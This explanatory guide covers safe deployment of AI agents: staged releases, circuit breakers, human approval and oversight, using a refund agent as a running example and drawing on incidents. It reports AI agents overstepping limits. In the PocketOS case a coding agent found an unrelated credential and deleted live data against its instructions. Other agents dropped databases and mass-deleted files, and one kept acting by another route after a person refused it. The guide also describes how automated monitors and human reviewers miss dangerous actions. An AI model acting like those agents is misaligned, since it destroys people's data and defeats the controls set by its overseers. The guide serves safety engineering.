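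The later stages last whole weeks because weekend requests may differ from weekday ones and complaints take time to arrive. Some card disputes will still arrive after their stage ends.

Reversing a release should be much easier than widening it. Any clerk or engineer on duty should be able to send all requests back to the clerks without asking permission. An unnecessary one-day pause at full use costs the retailer about $3,000 in lost savings.

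### What a stage can find

By the arithmetic already used for test runs, a fault that affects a share *p* of requests has this chance of occurring at least once in *n* requests:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Fourteen days at | Decisions | 1-in-500 fault | 1-in-10,000 fault | 1-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of requests | 280 | 43% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2,800 | over 99% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 14,000 | over 99% | 75% | 13% |
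| 100%, or a shadow run | 28,000 | over 99% | 94% | 24% |

Two weeks at 1% would more likely than not miss a fault that breaks the retailer's own criterion. These chances cover only whether the fault occurs, and the retailer still has to notice it. If staff recognise only 60% of wrong payments, the chance of catching the fault falls from 43% to about 29%.

A two-week shadow run covers 100 times as many decisions as two weeks at 1%, and issues no bad refunds. The 1% stage is therefore a poor way to measure the error rate, but it is useful for showing what happens after a decision, such as whether the payment arrives, whether the customer understands the message, and whether the case closes properly. Faults in these later steps tend to affect many requests, so a short stage is enough to find them. Sixty decisions give a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 request in 20.

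This is why the plan allows only three days at 1%. If the retailer spent 14 days on each step before full use, it would wait 70 days and forgo about $184,000 in savings, assuming that savings rise in proportion to the agent's share of requests. The plan in the table takes 45 days and forgoes about $120,000. That is still more than the $90,000 cost of the extra month of testing considered earlier, so a retailer with tight payment limits could reasonably shorten the plan further.

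Some problems depend on the scale of use. When the agent handles only 1% of cases, a fraudster will usually reach a clerk instead, so a wording that fools the agent is hard to discover and hardly worth repeating. The same wording will work every time once the agent handles all cases.

Staged release misses most rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 decisions has about a 9% chance of appearing in the 9,860 unsupervised decisions the agent makes before full use. At full use, it would appear every 50 days on average. That is acceptable if the fault costs $60, but if it could leak every customer's records, the retailer has to rely on restricted access instead of staged release.

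Giving the agent a small share of requests limits the loss only if what it can do with each request is also limited. The 20 requests a day at the 1% stage total about $1,200, but an agent that paid one of them repeatedly could lose far more.

### Circuit breakers

The loss from a runaway agent follows the same arithmetic as the loss from ordinary wrong payments, but over seconds rather than days:

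loss before a stop = actions per second × loss per action × seconds until the stop

Suppose the refund agent gets into a loop and pays ten refunds a second, and staff take 15 minutes to notice and stop it:

10 × $60 × 900 = $540,000

With a cap of $10,000 an hour, payments stop after about 17 seconds and the loss is at most $10,000. This works only if the software refuses any payment that would exceed the cap. If it only adds up payments afterwards and sends a warning, the loss again depends on how fast somebody reads it.

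People are rarely fast enough to stop an agent by hand before it does damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that a coding agent deleted files at that speed, or about 466 a second. A developer who stopped it after one minute would still have lost about 28,000 files.

#### What to measure

Total spending is the obvious quantity, but other limits can stop the same loop sooner:

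| What stops the loop | When | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice | 15 minutes | $540,000 |
| Cap of $10,000 an hour | 17 seconds | $10,000 |
| Cap of 20 payments a minute | 2 seconds | $1,200 |
| One payment per request | At the second payment | $60 |

The last rule is the easiest to apply and the strictest, because it compares the agent's outputs with its inputs. It catches a loop only if the loop repeats a single request. An agent that wrongly approved thousands of different claims would pass, so the retailer should keep the caps as well.

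Staff have to check a sample of decisions to catch an agent that makes bad ones at its normal pace. Suppose they check 100 random decisions a day, which takes a little over three hours, and halt the agent if they find two or more wrong payments. If 5% of decisions became wrong payments, costing $6,000 a day, they would have a 96% chance of halting it on the first day. If the rate rose only to 1%, halting it would take about four days on average.

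Partnership on AI recommends layering such checks before an action, during the work and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

#### Where to set the limit

A limit set too low causes false trips. With the daily sample, an agent that meets the criterion of 1 in 500 would trip the two-mistake rule about once every two months. A one-mistake rule would halt it every five or six days.

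The $10,000 hourly cap is twice the average, but ordinary variation could still trip it often. Suppose the busiest hour of the day averages $9,000 of refunds, 1.8 times the overall average, and individual refunds have a standard deviation of $60. The total for that hour would then have a standard deviation of about $1,040, and the cap would trip on about one day in six, or 60 times a year. Staff who see that many false alarms will learn to restart the agent without checking whether something is wrong.

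Raising the cap to $15,000 would nearly eliminate these false trips and add at most $5,000 to the loss from a real loop. If each false trip costs $100 in delays and clerks' time, the lower cap costs $6,000 a year. The higher cap is therefore better unless the retailer expects more than about one real loop a year. The retailer could also set a different cap for each hour of the day.

The retailer can test a proposed limit against its shadow run by counting how often the limit would have tripped. But the run covers only two weeks, or 336 hours, so by the rule of three, a limit that never tripped could still trip about once every five days. A year of old refund records is a better guide.

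#### What happens after a trip

A **safe state** is a condition in which the system can stop without causing further harm. For the refund agent, it is a queue with enough clerks to work through it. If the retailer has let most of its clerks go, a halt will leave up to 2,000 customers a day waiting, and managers will be tempted to override the breaker. The retailer might keep some trained staff on other work, or set the breaker to limit the agent to making suggestions instead of stopping it.

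The halt should last until a person has found the cause. If the cap reset every hour, an agent that started looping at midnight could lose $80,000 by 8 a.m. Before restarting the agent, staff must also check any payment that was in progress, or the agent may make it twice.

**Rollback** means returning to an earlier version. Qi and colleagues list provision for it among an agent's basic safeguards. Like a patch, it doesn't undo earlier harm, so the retailer needs a separate plan for recovering money and correcting records.

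#### Testing the breaker

The retailer needs to test the breaker to know that it works. It should run a copy of the agent in a loop on dummy accounts, making ten payments a second, and confirm that payments stop, that the alert wakes somebody, that the queue reaches the clerks, and that restarting doesn't pay anyone twice. It can then lower the live cap to $500 for one quiet hour to check that the real payment system enforces it. It should repeat both tests after any change to the payment system.

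Backups need to be tested too. In alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online courses, describes asking a coding agent to remove some duplicate cloud resources in February 2026. The agent used an old file that described the live platform, ran a command to destroy everything listed in it, and deleted two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon, the cloud provider, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later. He had never fully tested a restore. Software now rebuilds the database from a backup every night and runs a query to confirm that it works.

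### Knight Capital: a staged installation with no automatic stop

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software malfunctioned for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

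Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and meant to delete it. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked.

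When flagged orders reached that server, they triggered Power Peg, the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares already traded, and had never retested Power Peg afterwards. Power Peg therefore kept sending orders after each customer's order had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

Knight staged only the installation of the code. The programme had not yet started, so the early servers probably received none of the relevant orders. A stage with a small share of live orders might have revealed the fault but would not have limited the loss by itself, since one server and 212 orders were enough to start the disaster.

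Knight mainly lacked an automatic stop. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, reaching about $6.65 billion, so a working stop would have tripped in about a second. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, it would have been around $140,000.

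Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool raised no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails naming the Power Peg error. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The rollback then made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and flagged orders triggered Power Peg on those servers too. The engineers had not checked that the earlier version was safe with the orders now coming in.

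The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under its 2010 market access rule. The rule in effect requires a circuit breaker, because brokers must have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not check whether other systems could send wrong orders. The retailer could easily make the same mistake by adding a rule to block refunds like the last bad one without testing its overall cap.

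### CrowdStrike: an update that skipped the stages

A faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike shows what a first stage is for, although it involved ordinary software rather than an autonomous agent. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike updated its Windows sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers, and the update made the computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then the crash had disabled millions of devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

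CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new detection feature that expected 21 inputs when the sensor supplied only 20. In the tests and the first few live updates, the rule for the 21st input accepted any value, so the sensor never tried to read it. The July update required a specific value, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read the missing input. A separate checking program had approved the update because it also expected 21 inputs.

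CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that this update was "Rapid Response Content", which the company treated as data rather than code. CrowdStrike sent such content out quickly so that sensors could recognise new attacks, and had not staged it in the same way.

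The company relied on a stress test from March, the checking program, and four earlier updates of the same type that had worked. With no other evidence, four successes support only an 83% chance that the next update will work, according to Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

A small first stage would almost certainly have caught this fault. Affected computers crashed soon after loading the update, so releasing it to 1,000 machines first would have revealed the problem within minutes. Staging works best for catching faults like this, which are common, immediate and obvious.

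Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had. About 99% of sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later. CrowdStrike now sends each new update to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each step, and lets customers choose when they receive it.

### PocketOS: one action that no rate limit could catch

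The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is unusually well documented because the customer and the cloud provider both published accounts. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding agent was working in a staging environment when a login credential failed. The agent searched for another and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete the storage volume that held the live data.

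The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible reason afterwards. But both companies published the same deletion command.

Crane wrote that every credential from Railway, the cloud provider, had full power over a customer's account. Abdelwahab disagrees, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower credentials existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a credential gave it more access than the work needed.

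PocketOS was already using a staging environment, but it wasn't effectively separated from the live system. A staging environment isn't separate if the agent can find credentials for the live system inside it. Before relying on one, an organisation should search it for live credentials and try to reach the live system from within it.

When a person deleted data through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours and let them undo it. This stop was missing when a program sent the same command directly, so Railway deleted the data immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

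A limit on the number of actions would not have helped here, because a single action did all the damage. In such cases, the organisation has to reduce the loss that one action can cause.

Railway also kept off-site copies and recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware. Before that, PocketOS had used a three-month-old backup, and some car rental firms had no booking records for customers at the counter. Similar reports have continued. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes the reported loss of a Swedish reality show's final cut in October.

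The retailer can copy Railway's fix by holding each refund for two hours before sending it to the bank. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so few customers would notice. If the agent looped for 15 minutes, staff could cancel all $540,000 of refunds. Delaying refunds would not help if the agent leaked records.

### When a change sends the agent back

The evidence from each stage applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions, so changing any of them weakens that evidence. A new tool can raise the worst possible loss even if the agent's judgement stays the same. CrowdStrike's update changed data rather than code, and a retailer could just as easily approve a reworded prompt with too little checking because no programmer had changed the code.

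Experience in 2026 suggests that model changes often cause trouble. In the VentureBeat survey that Marshall reports, 55% of respondents whose companies had replaced a live system's model said the new one did as well or better. The other 45% said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model. These are respondents' own judgements, but nearly half reported problems, which is enough reason to repeat the stages.

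Companies have adapted to model changes in different ways. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that Box tests models together with the software around them because a new model may act differently. Customers of Tetrate, which sells software that picks a model for each request, try automatic selection with one team first. They make it the default only if the answers are as good as before and cost less. PayPal reduced its reliance on fine-tuning (extra training on a company's own examples) partly because it has to repeat that training for each new model.

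The retailer need not restart from the same point after every change:

| Change | Where the refund agent restarts |
|---|---|
| New model | Full set of tests, then the shadow run |
| Reworded instructions | Full set of tests, a short shadow run, then 1% |
| New tool or wider access | New risk rating and tests, then suggestions only for actions that use it |
| Higher payment limit | Tests of the new limit and the circuit breakers, then 1% of the newly covered requests |

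Repeating the process for a new version can be quicker than the original release because staff can compare it with the current agent. In a new shadow run, they would check the cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 1% of 28,000 requests, staff have 280 cases to check, which takes about nine hours. They still need to sample the cases where the versions agree, since both may share a weakness.

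#### Changes that the deployer did not make

A supplier can also change the model. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI vs CI*, warns that this may not trigger any of a company's tests, which normally run when its own programmers change something. The last result still shows a pass, even though the tests ran on the earlier model.

In November 2026 the coding service GitHub Copilot retired several models for business customers. AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) explains that default setups switched to the replacements automatically, while workflows tied to a retired model would fail. A failed workflow is disruptive but gets noticed, whereas the automatic switch keeps the service running while making earlier test results unreliable.

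The retailer should therefore request a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and ask for notice of its retirement date. It should also run the same few hundred requests every day and investigate any shift in the answers. This won't reveal small changes, but it should catch a replacement model that behaves very differently.

Retirement also means the retailer can't roll back to the old model. If the new model performs badly, the retailer can only fall back on its clerks or another model it has already tested. It should therefore start the new shadow run early enough to finish before the old model is retired.

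#### Urgent fixes

Sometimes waiting is dangerous too. If fraudsters discover a wording that makes the agent pay, the retailer can't spend 45 days releasing a correction. It can stop the losses immediately by sending all requests of that type to clerks while it tests the correction and releases it in stages.

Restrictions of this kind can usually go live at once, since they only remove something the agent could do. Staff should still watch the first hour closely, because Knight's engineers also believed they were removing a danger when they uninstalled the new code.

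## Human approval and supervision

A circuit breaker can stop an agent that pays too much or too fast, but it can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund. Many companies leave that judgement to a person, who approves the agent's actions or watches it work. How much protection this gives depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the person notices, and most measurements so far are discouraging.

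### Four forms of oversight

| Form | What the retailer's clerk does | When the clerk can prevent a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Confirms each refund before payment | Whenever the clerk spots the mistake |
| Approval of selected actions | Confirms only refunds above $200 | Only for refunds above $200 |
| Live supervision | Watches payments on a screen and can pause the agent | Only by reacting before the money leaves |
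| Review afterwards | Rechecks a sample the next day | Too late for those payments, but in time to prevent repeats |

All of these require enough time. At two minutes each, approving all 2,000 refunds would take 67 hours a day. If 5% of requests are above $200, approving only those takes a little over three hours. Under live supervision, one clerk can watch the whole screen, but the agent makes a decision every 43 seconds on average, so a clerk who needs two minutes for a proper check can keep up with only about a third of them.

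Reviewers also need to know what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. A clerk approving a refund needs to see the order, the returns policy and any earlier refunds, as well as the agent's summary.

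**Competence** means knowing the returns policy well enough to notice when the agent has misread it. Clerks who only approve the agent's suggestions may lose that knowledge, so the retailer should have them decide some requests without seeing a suggestion.

Reviewers need the authority to refuse, and a refusal has to stop the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an interviewee who refused several of an agent's requests. The agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. Managers can also weaken reviewers' authority, for example by judging clerks on how many refunds they clear in an hour, which makes careful clerks look slow.

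Some products make live supervision difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only 5 of the 30 agents it covered offered a "watch mode" for critical actions. Two web-browsing agents, from Browser Use and Perplexity, gave users no way to take part once the agent had started.

### What review costs and what it misses

The number of mistakes that get past the clerks depends on how many they see and how many of those they recognise:

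wrong payments that get through = wrong payments × (1 − share reviewed × share caught)

Suppose the agent wrongly pays 1 request in 200, or ten a day, and mistakes are equally common among large and small refunds.

| Share of reviewed mistakes that clerks catch | Get through per day if clerks review everything | Get through per day if clerks review only refunds above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 9.6 |
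| 60% | 4 | 9.7 |
| 14% | 8.6 | 9.9 |

Reviewing only large refunds prevents few mistakes but a larger share of the losses. If refunds above $200 average $300, they make up 5% of requests and a quarter of the value. If reviewers catch 60% of mistakes and a clerk costs $30 an hour, reviewing these refunds prevents $90 of losses a day and costs about $100. Reviewing every request prevents $360 a day and costs $2,000, two-thirds of what the agent saves.

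Full review therefore costs the retailer more than it saves by preventing ordinary mistakes. Selective review saves almost as much as it costs, and also offers some protection against an unusually large mistake.

The retailer can't work out the catch rate from the mistakes its clerks report. If the clerks stop six wrong payments a day, the agent might be making six, ten or 43, which would mean a catch rate of 100%, 60% or 14%.

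To find out how often clerks catch the agent's mistakes, the retailer has to plant requests that it knows the agent has got wrong, and make sure the payment system blocks them even if a clerk approves. If it plants 100 over a month and the clerks catch 60, their true catch rate for planted mistakes is probably between 50% and 69%. This is likely to overstate how often they catch mistakes in normal work, because five planted mistakes a day among 100 large refunds would make mistakes about ten times as common as usual, and people are better at finding things they see often.

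### How often people stop a bad action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a planted-error test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and approve or refuse the agent's actions. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%).

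An automated check, in which a second model evaluates each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the model and a tester would have blocked only six more, raising the total from 937 to 943.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A refund clerk who spends two minutes on each request would reach 50 in 100 minutes. Fatigue may not explain all of the drop, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

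These figures probably understate what a good reviewer can do. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a disaster would not have hurt them, and approving commands interrupted their main task. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. But even if a dedicated reviewer caught four times as many dangerous actions, almost half would still get through.

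#### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic also found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Stronger evidence is that many users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

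Of the 290 file reports, 80 involved actions that the user had approved automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture of experienced users. New users let Claude Code run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

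That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that runs without approvals also gives its user more chances to interrupt. The data show that experienced users are often present, but don't show whether they would notice a dangerous command.

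#### People outside software

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to participants for review, including all seven excessive ones. That group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions.

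A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They could have banned whole categories of action, but in 114 of 140 rules they chose to have the assistant ask each time. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about.

Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw short, plain descriptions and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Some participants may also have wanted the extra help. Among participants who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had asked for it.

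The groups did not differ reliably in how much control they felt they had, although the group with standing rules blocked far less. An organisation therefore shouldn't judge its reviewers' performance by how confident they are.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's driverless-car division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, explains in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) why this safeguard failed.

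The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over. The car was also programmed not to brake at full force if a crash was no longer avoidable. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

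The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of **automation complacency**, in which people monitor an automated system poorly, usually because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control, and it has contributed to aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is weaker in simple tasks, but people are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. A related problem is **automation bias**, in which people follow an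 automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

Improving an agent can make its supervision worse, because reviewers who rarely see mistakes can become complacent. Suppose the refund agent improves from 1 wrong payment in 200 to 1 in 2,000. A clerk who reviews 240 requests a day would go from seeing about one mistake a day to about one every eight days. If the clerk's catch rate fell from 60% to 20% as a result, the rate of mistakes getting through would fall from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. That is a fivefold improvement, compared with the tenfold improvement the retailer would have seen if the catch rate had stayed the same.

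Uber had reason to expect its operators to be inattentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it checked the cameras inside its cars infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars.

When Uber resumed testing, it brought back the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed cameras that sound a chime and alert a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These changes should help, but keeping the automatic brakes on might have helped more. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car's standard braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

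### The person who takes the blame

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. An Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*), but the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

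*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) had already described this risk, using the Tempe crash as one example. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed the system.

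Elish's clearest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The operators had acted on wrong information, and managers had ignored problems with the plant's filters, but newspapers blamed human error.

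The Tempe crash fits the argument less well. Vasquez was breaking a rule covered in her training, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had made the car depend on one person doing something people are known to do badly, and blaming her does not correct that decision.

If a retailer has clerks approve an AI agent's refunds, its log could show that a clerk approved a bad refund, but not that the clerk had 20 seconds and saw only the agent's summary. Managers could then blame the clerk for a workload that the managers set, and would have less reason to test the agent. The log should therefore record what the clerk saw and how long they had to decide.

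### Approval with better information

Elish's argument is a reason to improve the reviewer's position, and some evidence suggests that this reduces harm. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

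Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

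Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information could be due to chance. The volunteers were unpaid and expected to judge requests carefully, and they saw far more unsafe requests than a real reviewer would. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The volunteers also refused more safe requests, which matters a lot when nearly all requests are safe. Suppose clerks reviewing 100 large refunds a day performed as the volunteers did with the best screen, and 1 refund in 200 was wrong. They would stop a bad refund about every three days and refuse 14 good ones every day. Real clerks would probably refuse fewer, because they would know that most requests are fine. Even so, a second clerk should check each refusal before the customer hears about it.

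#### Asking less often

Reviewers can spend more time on each decision if they have fewer to make. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The retailer could block payments to other cards, allow refunds up to $200 and have a clerk decide the rest.

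Serious actions may be rare enough for a person to review each one. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate came from Anthropic's own model, which assessed each action in isolation. If it is roughly right, reviewing every irreversible action would mean checking about 8 in every 1,000 actions.

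People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans before answering, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangerous steps, because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

A model can do the sorting, though it makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* tested an earlier version of the automated check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

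The check does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead to a bad decision. The retailer could similarly limit the agent's influence on its clerks by showing them the order and the policy before the agent's recommendation.

Anthropic says that this check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave similar advice in August 2026 for major changes to live systems. Fewer prompts leave reviewers more time for each decision, but that helps only if they use it. In Yan's experiment, people who received ten prompts instead of 18 blocked no more of the excessive actions.

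### When oversight can replace some testing

If a test with planted errors shows that clerks catch at least half of wrong payments, the retailer can meet its limit of 1 in 500 with an agent that is wrong 1 time in 250. By the rule of three, demonstrating that error rate requires 750 test runs without an error instead of 1,500, which saves 25 hours of checking. But the clerks would then have to review every refund, which would take 67 hours a day, so for common mistakes testing takes far less staff time than approval.

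Approval is more useful for actions that are rare, important and can wait for a person to consider them, such as a $5,000 refund or the deletion of a live database. Testers may see too few of these actions to measure how often the agent gets them wrong. The organisation can reasonably launch with less test evidence about them if a person with full information must approve each one beforehand, and that person has caught most of the similar errors planted as a test. It still needs to test that the agent can't get round the approval step.

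Human oversight only appears to provide safety when harm happens too quickly for a person to stop, as in the nine-second PocketOS deletion. Reviewing a system's actions afterwards also can't justify less testing if the system could leak customers' records, because nobody can take leaked records back.

Human approval can also fail when the workload rises. If a product recall triples the number of large refunds to 300 a day, a clerk with a little over three hours to review them has 40 seconds for each instead of two minutes. A catch rate measured on a quiet day is a poor guide to the rate on a busy one, so the retailer should also test the clerk with planted errors on busy days, or make the agent wait when the queue gets too long.

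Some laws require human oversight, but complying with them doesn't show that reviewers catch mistakes. Until the retailer has measured how often its clerks catch the agent's mistakes, it should assume that they catch none and test the agent as if it were acting alone.

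## How driverless-car companies approve a launch

A driverless car makes decisions too quickly for anyone to approve each one, and a bad decision can kill someone who never agreed to the trial. Companies that run these cars therefore gather much more evidence before launch than most companies that use software agents. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, has published an unusually detailed account of how it approves a launch. Its recalls in 2025 and 2026 show what kinds of fault can remain after approval.

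### Waymo's twelve criteria

Before Waymo deploys a new version of its driving system, staff review it for use in a particular vehicle, service, set of places and range of conditions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), whose nine authors all work at Waymo, sets out the twelve criteria for this review.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it requires |
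|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from broken parts, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Staff have finished the analyses and tested the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do | Staff have analysed serious weaknesses and reduced or escalated them |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement | Each requirement passes its test, or staff track the remaining risk |
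| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start | A minimum score for each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity | An acceptable comparison with human crash rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Rates within set targets |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Minimum scores in scenarios, and target rates for priority rules |
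| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Performance in line with targets for the setting |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could seriously injure someone | Wide coverage and proficient driving |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible result | Staff have dealt with every bug in scope |
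| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Staff review each risk above "very low" and resolve it on time |
| Field safety | New problems with cars already in service | Staff assess them and can suspend the service |

Waymo tests collision avoidance in situations where another road user creates the danger. It compares the car's response with that of a model driver who is sober and always watching the road, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. To predict collision risk, Waymo combines real crashes and near misses with simulations of how those events could have turned out differently.

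Other criteria are mainly checks that staff have done the necessary work. A finished hazard analysis is weaker evidence than a measured crash rate, but it can cover hazards that are too rare to measure. The high-severity assessment also covers how often new dangerous scenarios turn up. The retailer might similarly count new types of failure before it stops testing.

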